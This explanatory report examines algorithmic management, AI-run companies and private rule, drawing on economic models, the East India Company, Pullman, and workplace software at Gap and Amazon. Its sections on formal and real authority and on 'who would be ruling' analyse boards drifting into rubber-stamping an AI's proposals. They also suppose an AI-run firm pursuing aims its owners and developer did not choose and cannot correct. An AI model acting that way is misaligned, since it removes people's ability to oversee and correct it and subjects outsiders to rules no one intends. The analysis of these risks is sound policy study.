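# Algorithmic management, AI-run firms and private rule

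## What private rule by an AI-run firm would mean

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as scheduling, instructing, monitoring, evaluating or dismissing workers. Since 2025 some companies have gone further and put AI systems in charge of whole small businesses, and in 2026 the US state of Delaware began considering a type of company that an AI would manage. These developments matter for political power as well as jobs. Governments already rely on a few private firms for services they could not quickly replace. If such a firm handed its decisions to an AI, the AI, or whoever controls it, might come to rule in practice over markets and infrastructure that states depend on, and over people who never agreed to it.

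### The terms

Algorithmic management is usually defined broadly. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses, from drawing up work schedules to sanctioning poor performance. The definition includes tools that don't use AI and software that only collects data on workers. Its breadth is one reason surveys that use it find such high rates of adoption.

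An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and code. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition when they catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, so they used four working criteria. An agent had to do most of a task without constant human input, break a broad aim such as making money into smaller ones, change things in the world through software, and cope with vague instructions. To meet the requirement for planning, it only had to use a tool at least three times without step-by-step guidance. A buyer can therefore learn little from the word "agent" about whether a product could run a company.

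An AI-run firm is a company in which AI makes most operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or works there. Such a firm needs no new law, since people can hold all the legal posts while an AI makes the decisions. Delaware's plan would bring the legal form closer to the practice. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Nay heads the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The AIC was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026) explained it to local readers in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

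Private rule means that a company sets and enforces rules for outsiders who cannot practically leave and whose state cannot practically override the company. This is a working term with no legal standing. De facto governance is any rule that exists in practice without a legal grant. The two overlap, but private rule can also have a legal grant, as it did when the East India Company governed under charters. A firm that controls a vital network may hold power over its users without any vote or legal grant.

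### Orders in place of bargains

Firms were small systems of command long before they bought software. Economists in the 1930s tended to describe the economy as coordinating itself through prices, but the British economist Ronald Coase pointed to firms as a large exception in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Inside a firm, a coordinator directs work that people outside it would arrange by bargaining. Coase observed that a workman who moves from one department to another does so because he was ordered to, not because relative prices changed.

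Coase explained the arrangement by the cost of using markets. Someone has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. An employment contract replaces these with a single agreement, in which the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits in return for pay. The contract sets the limits and leaves the details for later, which suits an employer who does not yet know what work will be needed next month. Coase found the same right to direct work in the employment law of the time, which distinguished employees from independent contractors by the employer's right to say when to work, what to do and how to do it.

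An employer who lets software issue the instructions has automated a form of command. The worker's duty to obey, and the limits on it, still come from the employment contract. In Coase's theory, a firm can command only people who have agreed to it and can resign. The theory gives a firm no authority over its customers, its suppliers or the town where it operates, so private rule would need some other source of authority.

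Size might be that source. Coase asked why one big firm does not produce everything, and answered that management has diminishing returns, because each further transaction costs more to organise and the person in charge makes more mistakes. Better managerial technique should therefore produce larger firms. If AI makes organising cheap, a firm could grow well past the point where human managers lose track. But Coase added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, and that the telephone would shrink firms if it reduced that cost more than the cost of managing. AI agents that find suppliers and negotiate contracts at almost no cost could also shrink firms in this way. The theory does not settle which effect would be larger.

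### Formal and real authority

One party can hold the right to give orders while another determines what those orders are. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the legal right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Their example is the large corporation, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

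Their model has a principal, who holds the legal right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and proposes. Suppose the principal is a company's board and the agent is an AI. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that an uninformed board would rather do nothing than pick blindly. If the board learns what the projects are worth, it chooses its own favourite, but if only the AI knows, the board approves the AI's proposal because the alternatives are to guess or to do nothing.

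Suppose the board has its own information in 10% of decisions and the AI in 90%, independently of each other. Four cases follow.

| Who has the information | Share of decisions | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | The board's choice |
| Board only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | The board's choice |
| AI only | (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81% | The AI's proposal |
| Neither | (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.9) = 9% | Nothing |

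The AI's view settles 81% of decisions, even though the board keeps every legal right. Those rights have little effect on decisions. If the board signed them over to the AI, the outcome would change only in the 9% of decisions where both have information, and only when they disagree.

The 81% figure measures how often the AI's proposal goes through, but the board might have liked most of those proposals. Aghion and Tirole express this with a congruence parameter, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. If α = 0.8, about 65% of all decisions follow an AI proposal that an informed board would also have picked, and about 16% follow one it would not have picked. Rubber-stamping also makes sense for the board. If its favourite project is worth B, approving the AI's proposals brings it 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.8B, or roughly 0.75B per decision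 on average, before the cost of checking. Approving only what it had investigated itself would bring 0.1B.

The 10% and 90% shares can also change, because in the model both sides choose how hard to look for information. The board's gain from a little more checking is (1 − αe)B, where e is the chance that the AI has the information. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.6B to 0.28B. A board with a better AI has less reason to check it, so the board's own share shrinks further. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also reduce checking, because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and a short deadline leads to a cursory check. An AI that produces hundreds of proposals, at any hour, would create both overload and urgency.

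Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model so that the AI gathers information for the owner. A human employee also investigates, which takes effort. The better the AI, the less effort the employee makes, which they call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In one version of their example, the employee's choices suit the owner perfectly and the AI has the final say. An AI that finds the answer half the time then leaves the owner with three quarters of what she would have had without it. An owner might therefore benefit from deliberately limiting an AI's reliability, though it is unclear whether many would do so.

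Much of this depends on the assumptions of the Aghion–Tirole model, in which information is all or nothing, the agent does not respond to money (in the basic version), and nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand. The most important assumption is that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that a board's formal authority becomes wholly ineffective only because of this assumption. If some project would cost the board money and the board can verify the AI's evidence, even an ignorant board can keep some real authority by refusing to sign until it has seen proof that rules the harmful project out.

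Aghion and Tirole's model also fits AI imperfectly. Human subordinates propose the wrong project to advance their careers, gain perks or make their work easier. When an AI's proposals diverge from what the board wants, the cause is more likely to be a badly specified goal, a training fault or a limit the developer built in. The model's calculations are the same whatever the cause, but its case for giving away formal authority applies less well to AI. Aghion and Tirole offer two main reasons to do so, that it encourages subordinates to show initiative and that it helps persuade them to take the job, and an AI needs neither inducement. A board therefore has less reason to cede its legal rights to an AI than to a human manager, but it can still lose real authority to one.

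### Four steps to private rule

The route from a scheduling program to private rule has four steps:

1. Software directs workers.
2. AI takes over the decisions of managers and executives.
3. Outsiders come to depend on the firm.
4. The state can no longer override the firm at a cost it is willing to bear.

Each step can happen without the next. Scheduling software has directed shop staff for years in companies where people decide everything else. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that most algorithmic management assists human managers rather than fully automating their decisions. An AI could run every part of an online shop while its customers remain free to buy elsewhere. A town may depend completely on one water company whose prices a public regulator sets.

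Outsiders may come to depend on a firm while humans still run it entirely. The shortest route to private rule by an AI-run firm might therefore be for a company that states already cannot do without to hand its decisions to an AI, since the AI would not have to win the market itself.

The second step is the hardest to see from outside, because it requires no formal handover. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a 2026 paper about research teams, points out that whoever controls which options people see can shape a decision without the right to approve it, and that the approval can become a formality. This applies to any approval procedure. In some workplaces, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a machine's recommendation becomes the default assignment and employees must justify departing from it, which can shift control further toward the machine. Aghion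 and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.

Their idea of contingent delegation is useful for the fourth step. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can step in afterwards, but only at a high cost. The principal therefore reverses a decision only when the harm exceeds the cost of reversal. Their examples include the impeachment of a president. A state that depends on a company is in much the same position. If suspending a payment network for a week would do more damage than a company rule that ministers object to, the rule will probably survive, whatever legal powers the ministers have.

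This gives a working test for private rule with three conditions. First, the company sets rules for outsiders and enforces them itself, for instance by cutting off access. Second, those outsiders cannot leave without losses they can't bear. Third, their state cannot reverse the company's decisions, and make the reversal last, without consequences it is unwilling to accept. Monopoly alone does not meet the test. A past reversal is better evidence of a state's ability to overrule the company than a legal power nobody has used. The result can differ between countries, since a firm's home government may be able to override it when a small foreign customer state cannot. It can also change over time, since a government at war may accept consequences it would refuse in peacetime.

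### Who would be ruling

If an AI-run firm did meet it, the ruler could be the firm's owners, the developer of the AI model, or the AI itself.

The owners are the most familiar candidates for who would rule through an AI-run firm. They set the AI's goals and can replace it, and their firm would employ fewer people who might object, leak or resign. This could give them more control than shareholders have in an ordinary corporation, though they could have less if they check one decision in ten and approve the rest.

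A developer's influence comes through training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates judgement to an AI whose limits an outside vendor has set. The company can change its workflow and its instructions to the AI, but it cannot undo the vendor's training. Park used 20 business dilemmas to test how tightly that training constrains the AI. In one, contamination at a food plant is rising but still within the legal limit, and managers must either keep operating and monitor it or halt production. Park gave each model each dilemma 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors.

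Pressure reversed the majority answer in 67% of the cases where a raw version of Meta's Llama had at first favoured the option in line with vendors' stated values. The rate was 8.8% for the same model after Meta's further training, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Training also changed how Llama ranked a company's stakeholders when Park asked it to. Shareholders came first in 69% of the raw model's answers and 28% of the trained model's, while customers came first in 8% and 42% respectively.

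The models were small and have since been overtaken, the prompts were short, and halting production at a contaminated plant is hardly a seizure of power. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a client's instructions often fail to override limits set by the developer's training. Those limits work like a veto over some options, but to rule through its clients a developer would need more, such as the ability to steer their decisions towards its own ends or a believable threat to withdraw the model. This possibility is worth taking seriously because so few developers supply the models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a change by one developer could alter the conduct of many firms at once. A company that trains and hosts its own model would avoid most of this risk.

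The AI itself would be the ruler only if the firm followed aims that neither the owners nor the developer had chosen, and neither could correct it. An AI that settles 81% of decisions does not by itself meet that description. It could have real authority simply by having better information than the person who signs, while doing exactly what its owners asked. Conflicts show which case applies. If the owners change the AI's instructions and the firm changes course, the owners rule. If the developer can impose a change that the owners oppose and cannot escape by switching vendors, the developer rules. It is also possible that nobody would rule deliberately. If the owners have stopped paying attention, the developer cannot see into its clients' affairs and the AI is still following an old instruction, the firm could subject millions of people to rules that no one currently intends.

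## Companies that governed before software, 1600 to 1946

The English East India Company's rule of Bengal in the late eighteenth century meets the working test for private rule. The Company taxed millions of people who had never agreed to its authority and had no practical way to leave, and their own rulers could no longer stop it. Britain's Parliament could, but it passed its first major law on the subject in 1773 and did not remove the Company from government until 1858. American company towns had much less power over their residents, and courts restrained them more easily.

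### How a trading company came to govern Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter in 1600. The charter let it license English trade with the East Indies, make laws and punish offenders, so long as its laws did not conflict with England's. Later monarchs added to these powers, as Srivastava (2022) recounts in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. The Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, received Bombay in 1669, and could mint money from 1677.

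Monarchs gave these powers away because European states of the time lacked the money and the officials to govern overseas, Phillips and Sharman (2020) argue in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. A company could raise money from private investors, keep it invested for years and pay for its own defence out of trade. Phillips and Sharman call these companies company-states, a term that the historian Philip Stern coined. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy them but would not give up control, so investors mostly stayed away.

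Distance then expanded the powers the monarchs had delegated. A voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so an answer to a question from Calcutta took about ten, and a war could begin and end in that time. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company, a similar body in North America, told their agents there that people on the spot could better judge its affairs, and left the trade to their discretion. Like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, the managers in London kept formal authority while their agents overseas gained real authority.

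An English charter gave the Company no authority over Indians, so it needed grants from the Mughal emperors. Its directors told their agents to obtain these in the Company's name, not the English nation's, which helped to keep English officials out of its affairs. In England, the Company defended its monopoly in court. In 1684, the judges in its case against Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, traced the monopoly to the king's power over trade, but added that the Company's long possession of it "will in time give a right".

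The Company took Bengal by war, then gained the legal right to tax it. In 1756 the province's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city and defeated Siraj at Plassey in 1757. The Company defeated the emperor and his allies in 1764, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects, an army of fifty thousand and an income of five to six million a year. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, estimates that revenue from the Company's territories rose from about £3 million in 1764, the year before the grant, to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853. The Company fielded 3,000 men at the Battle of Plassey, and its entire standing army numbered 153,000 in 1808. Military spending took 81% of revenue in 1796–97.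 The Company also borrowed heavily, and it raised about 90% of its war finance in India, so it could fight there without first asking Parliament for money.

The Company also found an administrative way to make landlords pay their taxes, which was cheaper than using soldiers. Earlier rulers of Bengal had sent officers with armed men to landlords who defaulted, but rarely took their land. Between 1770 and 1793, Roy explains, the Company made estates easier to sell, set up courts to settle claims to them, and auctioned the land of anyone who fell behind.

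### How Parliament took power back

In 1767 the Company agreed to pay Parliament £400,000 a year in place of any claim on Bengal's revenue. Wars, corruption and the loss of tea sales in America soon left the Company unable to pay, and the Bengal famine of 1770 also reduced that revenue. By 1772 it needed a bailout of £1.5 million.

The bailout gave the prime minister, Lord North, a chance to regulate the Company. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general for the Company's Indian territories and brought the Company under closer parliamentary oversight. But North avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the trading monopoly alone, because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain and because the Company had many friends in Parliament.

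The next attempt showed that reversals were hard to sustain. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, over the imprisonment of the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August. In October, as Hastings gained ground in a war against the Marathas, they changed their minds and kept him.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further, setting up six government commissioners to supervise the Company and forbidding it to pursue conquest. Hastings still intervened in a dispute in Delhi that the directors had told him to avoid. The directors admitted that they often could not find out what posts in India were really worth, and left the initial decision about which to cut to him. After Hastings came home, the politician Edmund Burke led his impeachment, in a trial that lasted seven years and ended in acquittal in 1795. The Company's territory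 kept growing for another half-century, though by then the government shared responsibility for its wars.

The Company lost its monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and stopped trading altogether in 1833, which left it as an administrator. In 1857 its Indian soldiers began a rebellion that spread across northern India, and in 1858 the British Crown took over, so Indians remained under foreign rule.

Phillips and Sharman give two reasons for the decline of company-states. Conquest left them with armies and administrations that cost more than they earned, while European governments built professional civil services that could rule at a distance. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. When governments revived the model in Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, the new companies soon collapsed or kept operating at a loss.

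Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders and concludes that there was also a political reason: the Company had come to treat its power as its own right, no longer as delegated by the Crown, and Parliament could not tolerate this. The directors discussed the Company's rights most often in 1773. That fits the argument, but directors facing a hostile bill would have discussed those rights whatever they believed about sovereignty. The financial crisis explains the timing better, because Parliament had debated the Company's claims since 1767 but imposed real conditions only when the Company needed money from Parliament.

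### Pullman, Illinois

The Pullman Palace Car Company made railway sleeping cars under an Illinois charter of 1867. Around 1880 it bought cheap land outside Chicago and built a factory and some 2,200 houses and flats there. It also owned the streets, church, theatre, hotel and school buildings, and ran the gas, water and sewer systems. The state's lawyers later put the town's population at 12,000.

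The Pullman company set rents in its town to earn 6% on its investment, according to its own account, *The Strike at Pullman*. George Pullman, its founder, said in a statement reproduced by the Illinois State Museum that the homes had earned only 3.82% in each of the past two years, and that hundreds of them rented for just $6 to $9 a month. Tenants objected to paying the same rent after the company cut their wages. The federal commission on the strike found that these cuts averaged about 25% between September 1893 and May 1894, during a depression, according to an extract in the museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. The company did not cut managers' salaries.

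Pullman's workers went on strike in May 1894. In June the American Railway Union, under Eugene Debs, began a boycott of Pullman cars that some 50,000 workers joined, according to *The Pullman Strike and Boycott*, and rail traffic stopped across much of the country. The U.S. Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* put the railways' lost earnings at about $4.7 million and the lost wages of Pullman's own employees at $350,000 or more. George Pullman refused arbitration. In *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, he said that the size of the losses had nothing to do with it, since wages were "a matter that the company should decide for itself". He also conceded that the company had made money that year. The federal government sided with the company, obtaining an injunction against the strike and sending troops.

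Illinois took the town from the Pullman company in court. The state's attorney general, Maurice Moloney, argued that a company chartered to make railway cars had no power to own a town. The state's Supreme Court agreed in October 1898, in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, with three judges dissenting. It held that the company could do only what its charter allowed and what that work required. The company claimed that it could not have attracted skilled workers without housing them, but the judges replied that private builders and shopkeepers would have supplied whatever the workers needed because the town was so near Chicago. They let the company keep its Chicago office building and go on selling alcohol on its trains, but held that owning an entire town was against public policy.

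The company also argued that Illinois had known about the town since the early 1880s, had taxed it and had never objected. The judges in 1898 held that the state had not lost any rights by delaying, although the judges in 1684 had thought that long possession might create a right.

Pullman fails the test for private rule. Most residents were employees and their families, another city was a few miles away, and the state could separate the houses from the factory without interrupting rail service. But the judgment did not end company towns, because the court accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might have to house its workers. In 1922–23 about half of American bituminous coal miners still lived in company housing. The share was 9% in Illinois and Indiana and almost 80% in West Virginia.

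### A pavement in Chickasaw

Those figures come from a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a case about Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned by the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. Chickasaw looked like any other American town, with a shopping street and a post office, and the company paid a county deputy to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on the pavement when she learned she needed the company's permission and would not get it. She refused to leave. The deputy arrested her, and Alabama convicted her of trespass.

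The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Alabama had argued in effect that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Hugo Black answered that the more an owner opens property to the public for his advantage, the more its users' rights limit his own. He added that a city could not have banned Marsh's leaflets, and that people in a company town needed uncensored information as much as anyone else. Justice Stanley Reed objected in dissent that the decision let people stay on private land against the owner's wishes to spread their religious views.

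The judgment let the company keep the town and even close it to the public. It only stopped the company from using the criminal law to suppress speech there. Later courts applied the rule narrowly. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a shopping centre.

### Private government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that the company town was an extreme case of the private government found in most American workplaces. She says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when the people under it have no say in how it works and no standing to call it to account. One of her examples is Ford, which once sent investigators into workers' homes to check how they lived.

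The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that Anderson underrates the freedom to leave. He argued that employers compete for staff, so one who bullies workers will have to pay them more or lose them. Anderson's answer is that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Cowen also defended some dismissals over what employees say outside work, arguing that such dismissals protect colleagues.

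Cowen's argument is strongest when jobs are plentiful. Pullman cut wages in a depression, when a worker who quit could lose the family's home as well as its income. The argument does not apply to Bengal, where the Company's subjects were not its employees and had no rival tax collector to choose. Anderson's concept of private government is also broader than private rule, since it can include an unpleasant office that is far from private rule.

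### Where the comparison with modern firms fails

The East India Company had an army. No technology company has anything similar, so a government can send the police to seize its buildings or arrest its managers. The army mattered most in India, where the Company defeated its opponents in battle, and less in Britain, because Parliament never had to fight it. Parliament held back from replacing the Company because it wanted the revenue, the Company had supporters among its members, and no other administration was ready to take over. Similar obstacles could protect an unarmed firm, especially if a state depended on it for a service such as communications.

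The Company's charter also let it make laws and punish people, powers an ordinary company lacks. But governments could use a charter against a company. Parliament could rewrite the Company's charter when it came up for renewal, and Illinois based its lawsuit against Pullman on Pullman's charter. Modern American company law generally lets a corporation pursue any lawful business, so the argument that broke up Pullman's town would rarely succeed today.

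The ten-month delays that were one source of the Company's independence are gone, and a regulator can now question a chief executive the same afternoon. But the regulator or the chief executive may still know too little to challenge what the firm's systems have decided.

Enforcement may be the most important difference. Gulf Shipbuilding needed a deputy sheriff and a trespass law to remove one woman from a pavement, and this produced a conviction that the Supreme Court could overturn. A firm can close a customer's account without either one. The Company's land auctions are a closer precedent, though they still relied on courts that the Company had to set up itself.

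## Software begins to schedule and supervise workers, 2000 to 2020

In Coase's account, an employment contract leaves the details of the work for the employer to decide later. During the 2000s, large retailers began using software to set one of those details, workers' hours. Over the next decade, Amazon used software to track the pace of warehouse work and issue warnings, and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft used it to supervise drivers who rarely dealt with a manager.

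The practice got its name in 2015, when Lee, Kusbit and colleagues used the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* for both the software and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support it. Those devices matter because a company can't use star ratings to discipline workers until it decides what happens to those with low scores.

### From a sales forecast to a shift

In the mid-2000s, vendors sold scheduling programs by promising that the software would free store managers for other work. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how such programs worked in retail. A company's finance department forecast a store's sales or customer numbers by taking the figures from the same week of the previous year and adjusting them for business trends and the weather. Head office then converted the forecast into a budget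 of labour hours. The program assigned those hours to full-time staff first and divided the rest among part-timers according to their stated availability. At the clothing chain Gap, where the research took place, only 5% of hourly shop staff worked full-time, so almost everyone depended on the hours left over.

Retailers keep their formulas private, so this example uses invented figures for one clothes shop to show the steps. The shop opens from 9 am to 9 pm, expects the same pattern of customers every day, and schedules one assistant for every 20 customers an hour, rounded up.

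| Time | Forecast customers per hour | Assistants needed | Customers per hour if demand is 30% lower | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am–1 pm | 40 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 1–5 pm | 80 | 4 | 56 | 3 |
| 5–9 pm | 100 | 5 | 70 | 4 |
| Staff hours per day | | 44 | | 36 |

The program gives eight-hour shifts to three full-timers, two from 9 to 5 and one from 1 to 9. They cover 24 of the 44 hours. Five four-hour part-time shifts, one in the afternoon and four in the evening, cover the other 20.

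If the shop then gets 30% fewer customers than forecast, it needs eight fewer staff hours a day, a cut of 18%. The full-timers keep their hours, so the manager cancels one part-time shift in the afternoon and one in the evening, which cuts part-time hours by 40%, from 20 to 12.

The effect on one person can be larger still. A part-timer might expect 20 hours that week, in two afternoon shifts and three evening shifts. If the shortfall lasts all week, she loses both afternoons, because hers were the only part-time shifts the manager could cancel then. If the manager picks which evening shifts to cancel at random, she also has a 58% chance of losing at least one. Losing one evening would leave her with 8 hours instead of 20 and, at $11 an hour, $88 instead of $220. She may also have turned down other work to be available for the cancelled shifts. Some employers made cancelling easier by using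 on-call shifts, tentative bookings that a store could cancel a few hours before they began.

The forecast can also reinforce understaffing. Williams and colleagues point out that if a thinly staffed shop loses sales, the next year's program starts from the lower sales figure and allots fewer hours again.

At Gap, changes in customer traffic accounted for only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 staff hours to prepare for it.

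### What unstable hours did to workers

Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest American retail and food-service companies between June 2016 and October 2017. About two-thirds learned their schedule less than two weeks ahead, and a third less than one week. In the previous month, 26% had worked on call, 14% had a shift canceled, and half had worked a "clopening", closing the store at night and opening it the next morning. A worker's longest and shortest weeks that month differed by an average of 32%.

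Workers with unstable schedules were worse off on every measure. Schneider and Harknett estimated that 64% of workers who had lost a shift were in psychological distress, compared with 43% of those who had not, after adjusting for wages, household income, family circumstances and other differences. They also estimated that 82% of those who had lost a shift slept poorly, compared with 72% of those who had not, and that 43% were unhappy, compared with 26%. All three outcomes were more strongly associated with schedules than with hourly pay.

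Schneider and Harknett recruited people through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the national service workforce, but weighting cannot show whether cancelled shifts caused the distress. Managers may cancel the shifts of people who are already struggling, and a store that cancels shifts may treat its staff badly in other ways. The prediction that ending on-call shifts would cut distress among affected workers by 15 percentage points therefore assumes that the link is causal. The survey also didn't distinguish schedules made by software from those made by managers, so it cannot isolate the effect of software. In an earlier version of the paper, Schneider and Harknett (2018) cite an experiment by the economists Mas and Pallais, in which workers were willing to give up 20% of their wages for a job with a week's notice of their hours. This suggests that short notice was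 a burden to workers, though the experiment didn't measure harm to health.

### The trial at Gap

Williams and colleagues tested ways to make schedules more stable at 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Gap had just told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. In 19 of the 28, managers also tried to keep shift times consistent, give people the same shifts each week and offer a core group at least 20 hours, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Gap spent about $31,200 on extra staff hours at 13 of the 19.

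Median sales rose by 7% relative to the nine comparison stores, and sales per hour worked rose by 5%. Williams and colleagues valued the gain at $2.9 million over 35 weeks. A later analysis in the journal *Management Science* found a 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% saving in labour, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. The effect on sales was smaller but still profitable. The workers gained less than the company. Their hours became only modestly more stable, and most did not get more hours. Overall staff turnover stayed the same, though experienced staff were more likely to remain.

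The trial was small, and Williams and colleagues assigned only 25 of the 28 stores at random, because three pilot stores went straight into the treatment group. It also tested several changes at once, so its results can't show which one worked. But it is better evidence about cause than the survey, and its results count against the software. Managers in the treatment stores usually overrode part or all of the program's schedule. Williams and colleagues argue that the scheduling algorithms, most of which derived from methods for scheduling factory machines, counted the wages a store saved by cutting hours but left out the costs of poor service, theft, untidy shelves and losing people who knew the stock.

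Gap had still not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. After the trial, it cut the notice period for schedules to ten days. By February 2020, however, six American cities and one state had laws on unpredictable schedules, according to Harknett and Schneider's *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (2020).

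### Scan rates and minutes off task

Warehouse workers produce the data used to supervise them. Each scan of an item leaves a record, and software can use these records to calculate how many items a worker scans per hour and how long each pause lasts.

Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) draws on court records to show in unusual detail how Amazon used such figures. Gerald Bryson counted stock at the company's Staten Island warehouse. He slowed down after a written warning about mistakes, and in December 2018 Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when it expected 478. He raised his rate to 371 but got two more write-ups that month. In January he counted nearly 8,000 items in four days, and Amazon praised him. A worker in New Jersey had beaten his target for weeks, but Amazon warned him that he could be dismissed when his rate slipped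 to 164 an hour, against a target of about 175.

Amazon told Reuters that its targets were fair and reflected what most of a team was achieving. Such a target could rise as slower workers leave, though Reuters did not report whether Amazon's had.

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) gave managers at Staten Island written rules on idle time, which the company calls time off task. The document is undated. Its limits apply to a single day, so it probably predates June 2021, when Amazon said it had begun averaging idle time over a longer period.

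The software added up every gap of at least five minutes, with an allowance for breaks and team meetings. If a worker's shift had gaps of 4, 7, 12 and 16 minutes, the software would skip the first and count 35 minutes. The manager would then have to ask the worker to explain the gaps. If a tracking fault had caused the 12-minute gap, the manager could deduct it, and the remaining 23 minutes would fall below the threshold for a warning. If the manager deducted nothing, the penalty would depend on the worker's record over the previous 12 months.

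| Time off task in one day | No earlier warning | Already on a first written warning | Already on a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

The same 35 minutes could therefore lead to a first warning or to dismissal. The rules gave managers some discretion. Managers were to pick out the worst offender on each shift rather than punish everyone over the limit, and to involve human resources before issuing any warning. Workers with at least 90 days' service could appeal certain penalties to the site's leader or to a panel mostly of other hourly workers, but agency staff could not.

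In September 2018, Amazon's lawyer described a more automatic arrangement in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported from the letter that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site in about a year for missing productivity quotas. According to CBS News, the site was in Baltimore and the total was about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of the staff. The system issued the warnings. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, a manager who accepted the worker's explanation could stop a warning, but after several warnings the system ended the worker's employment. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone.

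The two accounts could both be true if managers could stop a warning but did not have to approve it. Amazon could then dismiss a worker without any manager acting, and still say that a human was in charge. Aghion and Tirole would judge real authority by how often managers stepped in, but the press reports gave no figure.

Warnings were common. In the year to April 2020, Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, with about 5,300 employees, issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", a term that covers warnings, suspensions and dismissals. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued more than 15,000 with about 4,200 workers, and one in North Haven, Connecticut, just over 5,000 with about 4,800. That is roughly 2.5, 3.6 and 1 per job, although high staff turnover would spread them over more people. If all three sites used the same tracking software, it did not make discipline uniform. Amazon told Reuters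 that the individual write-ups did not reflect its current policies, and that some managers had wrongly punished people they should have coached.

### Fifteen seconds to accept a ride

Uber and Lyft went further because they had no shift managers from the start. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 of their drivers and 12 passengers, with the drivers spread across 13 American cities. They also read 128 posts by drivers in online forums and 132 items the companies had published.

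When a passenger asked for a ride, the software usually offered it to the nearest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. The driver could refuse only by letting the time run out. Each refusal lowered the driver's acceptance rate, so a driver who let 3 of 20 offers pass had a rate of 85%. The companies sometimes guaranteed hourly pay to drivers whose acceptance rate was above a set level, and drivers with low rates risked losing their accounts.

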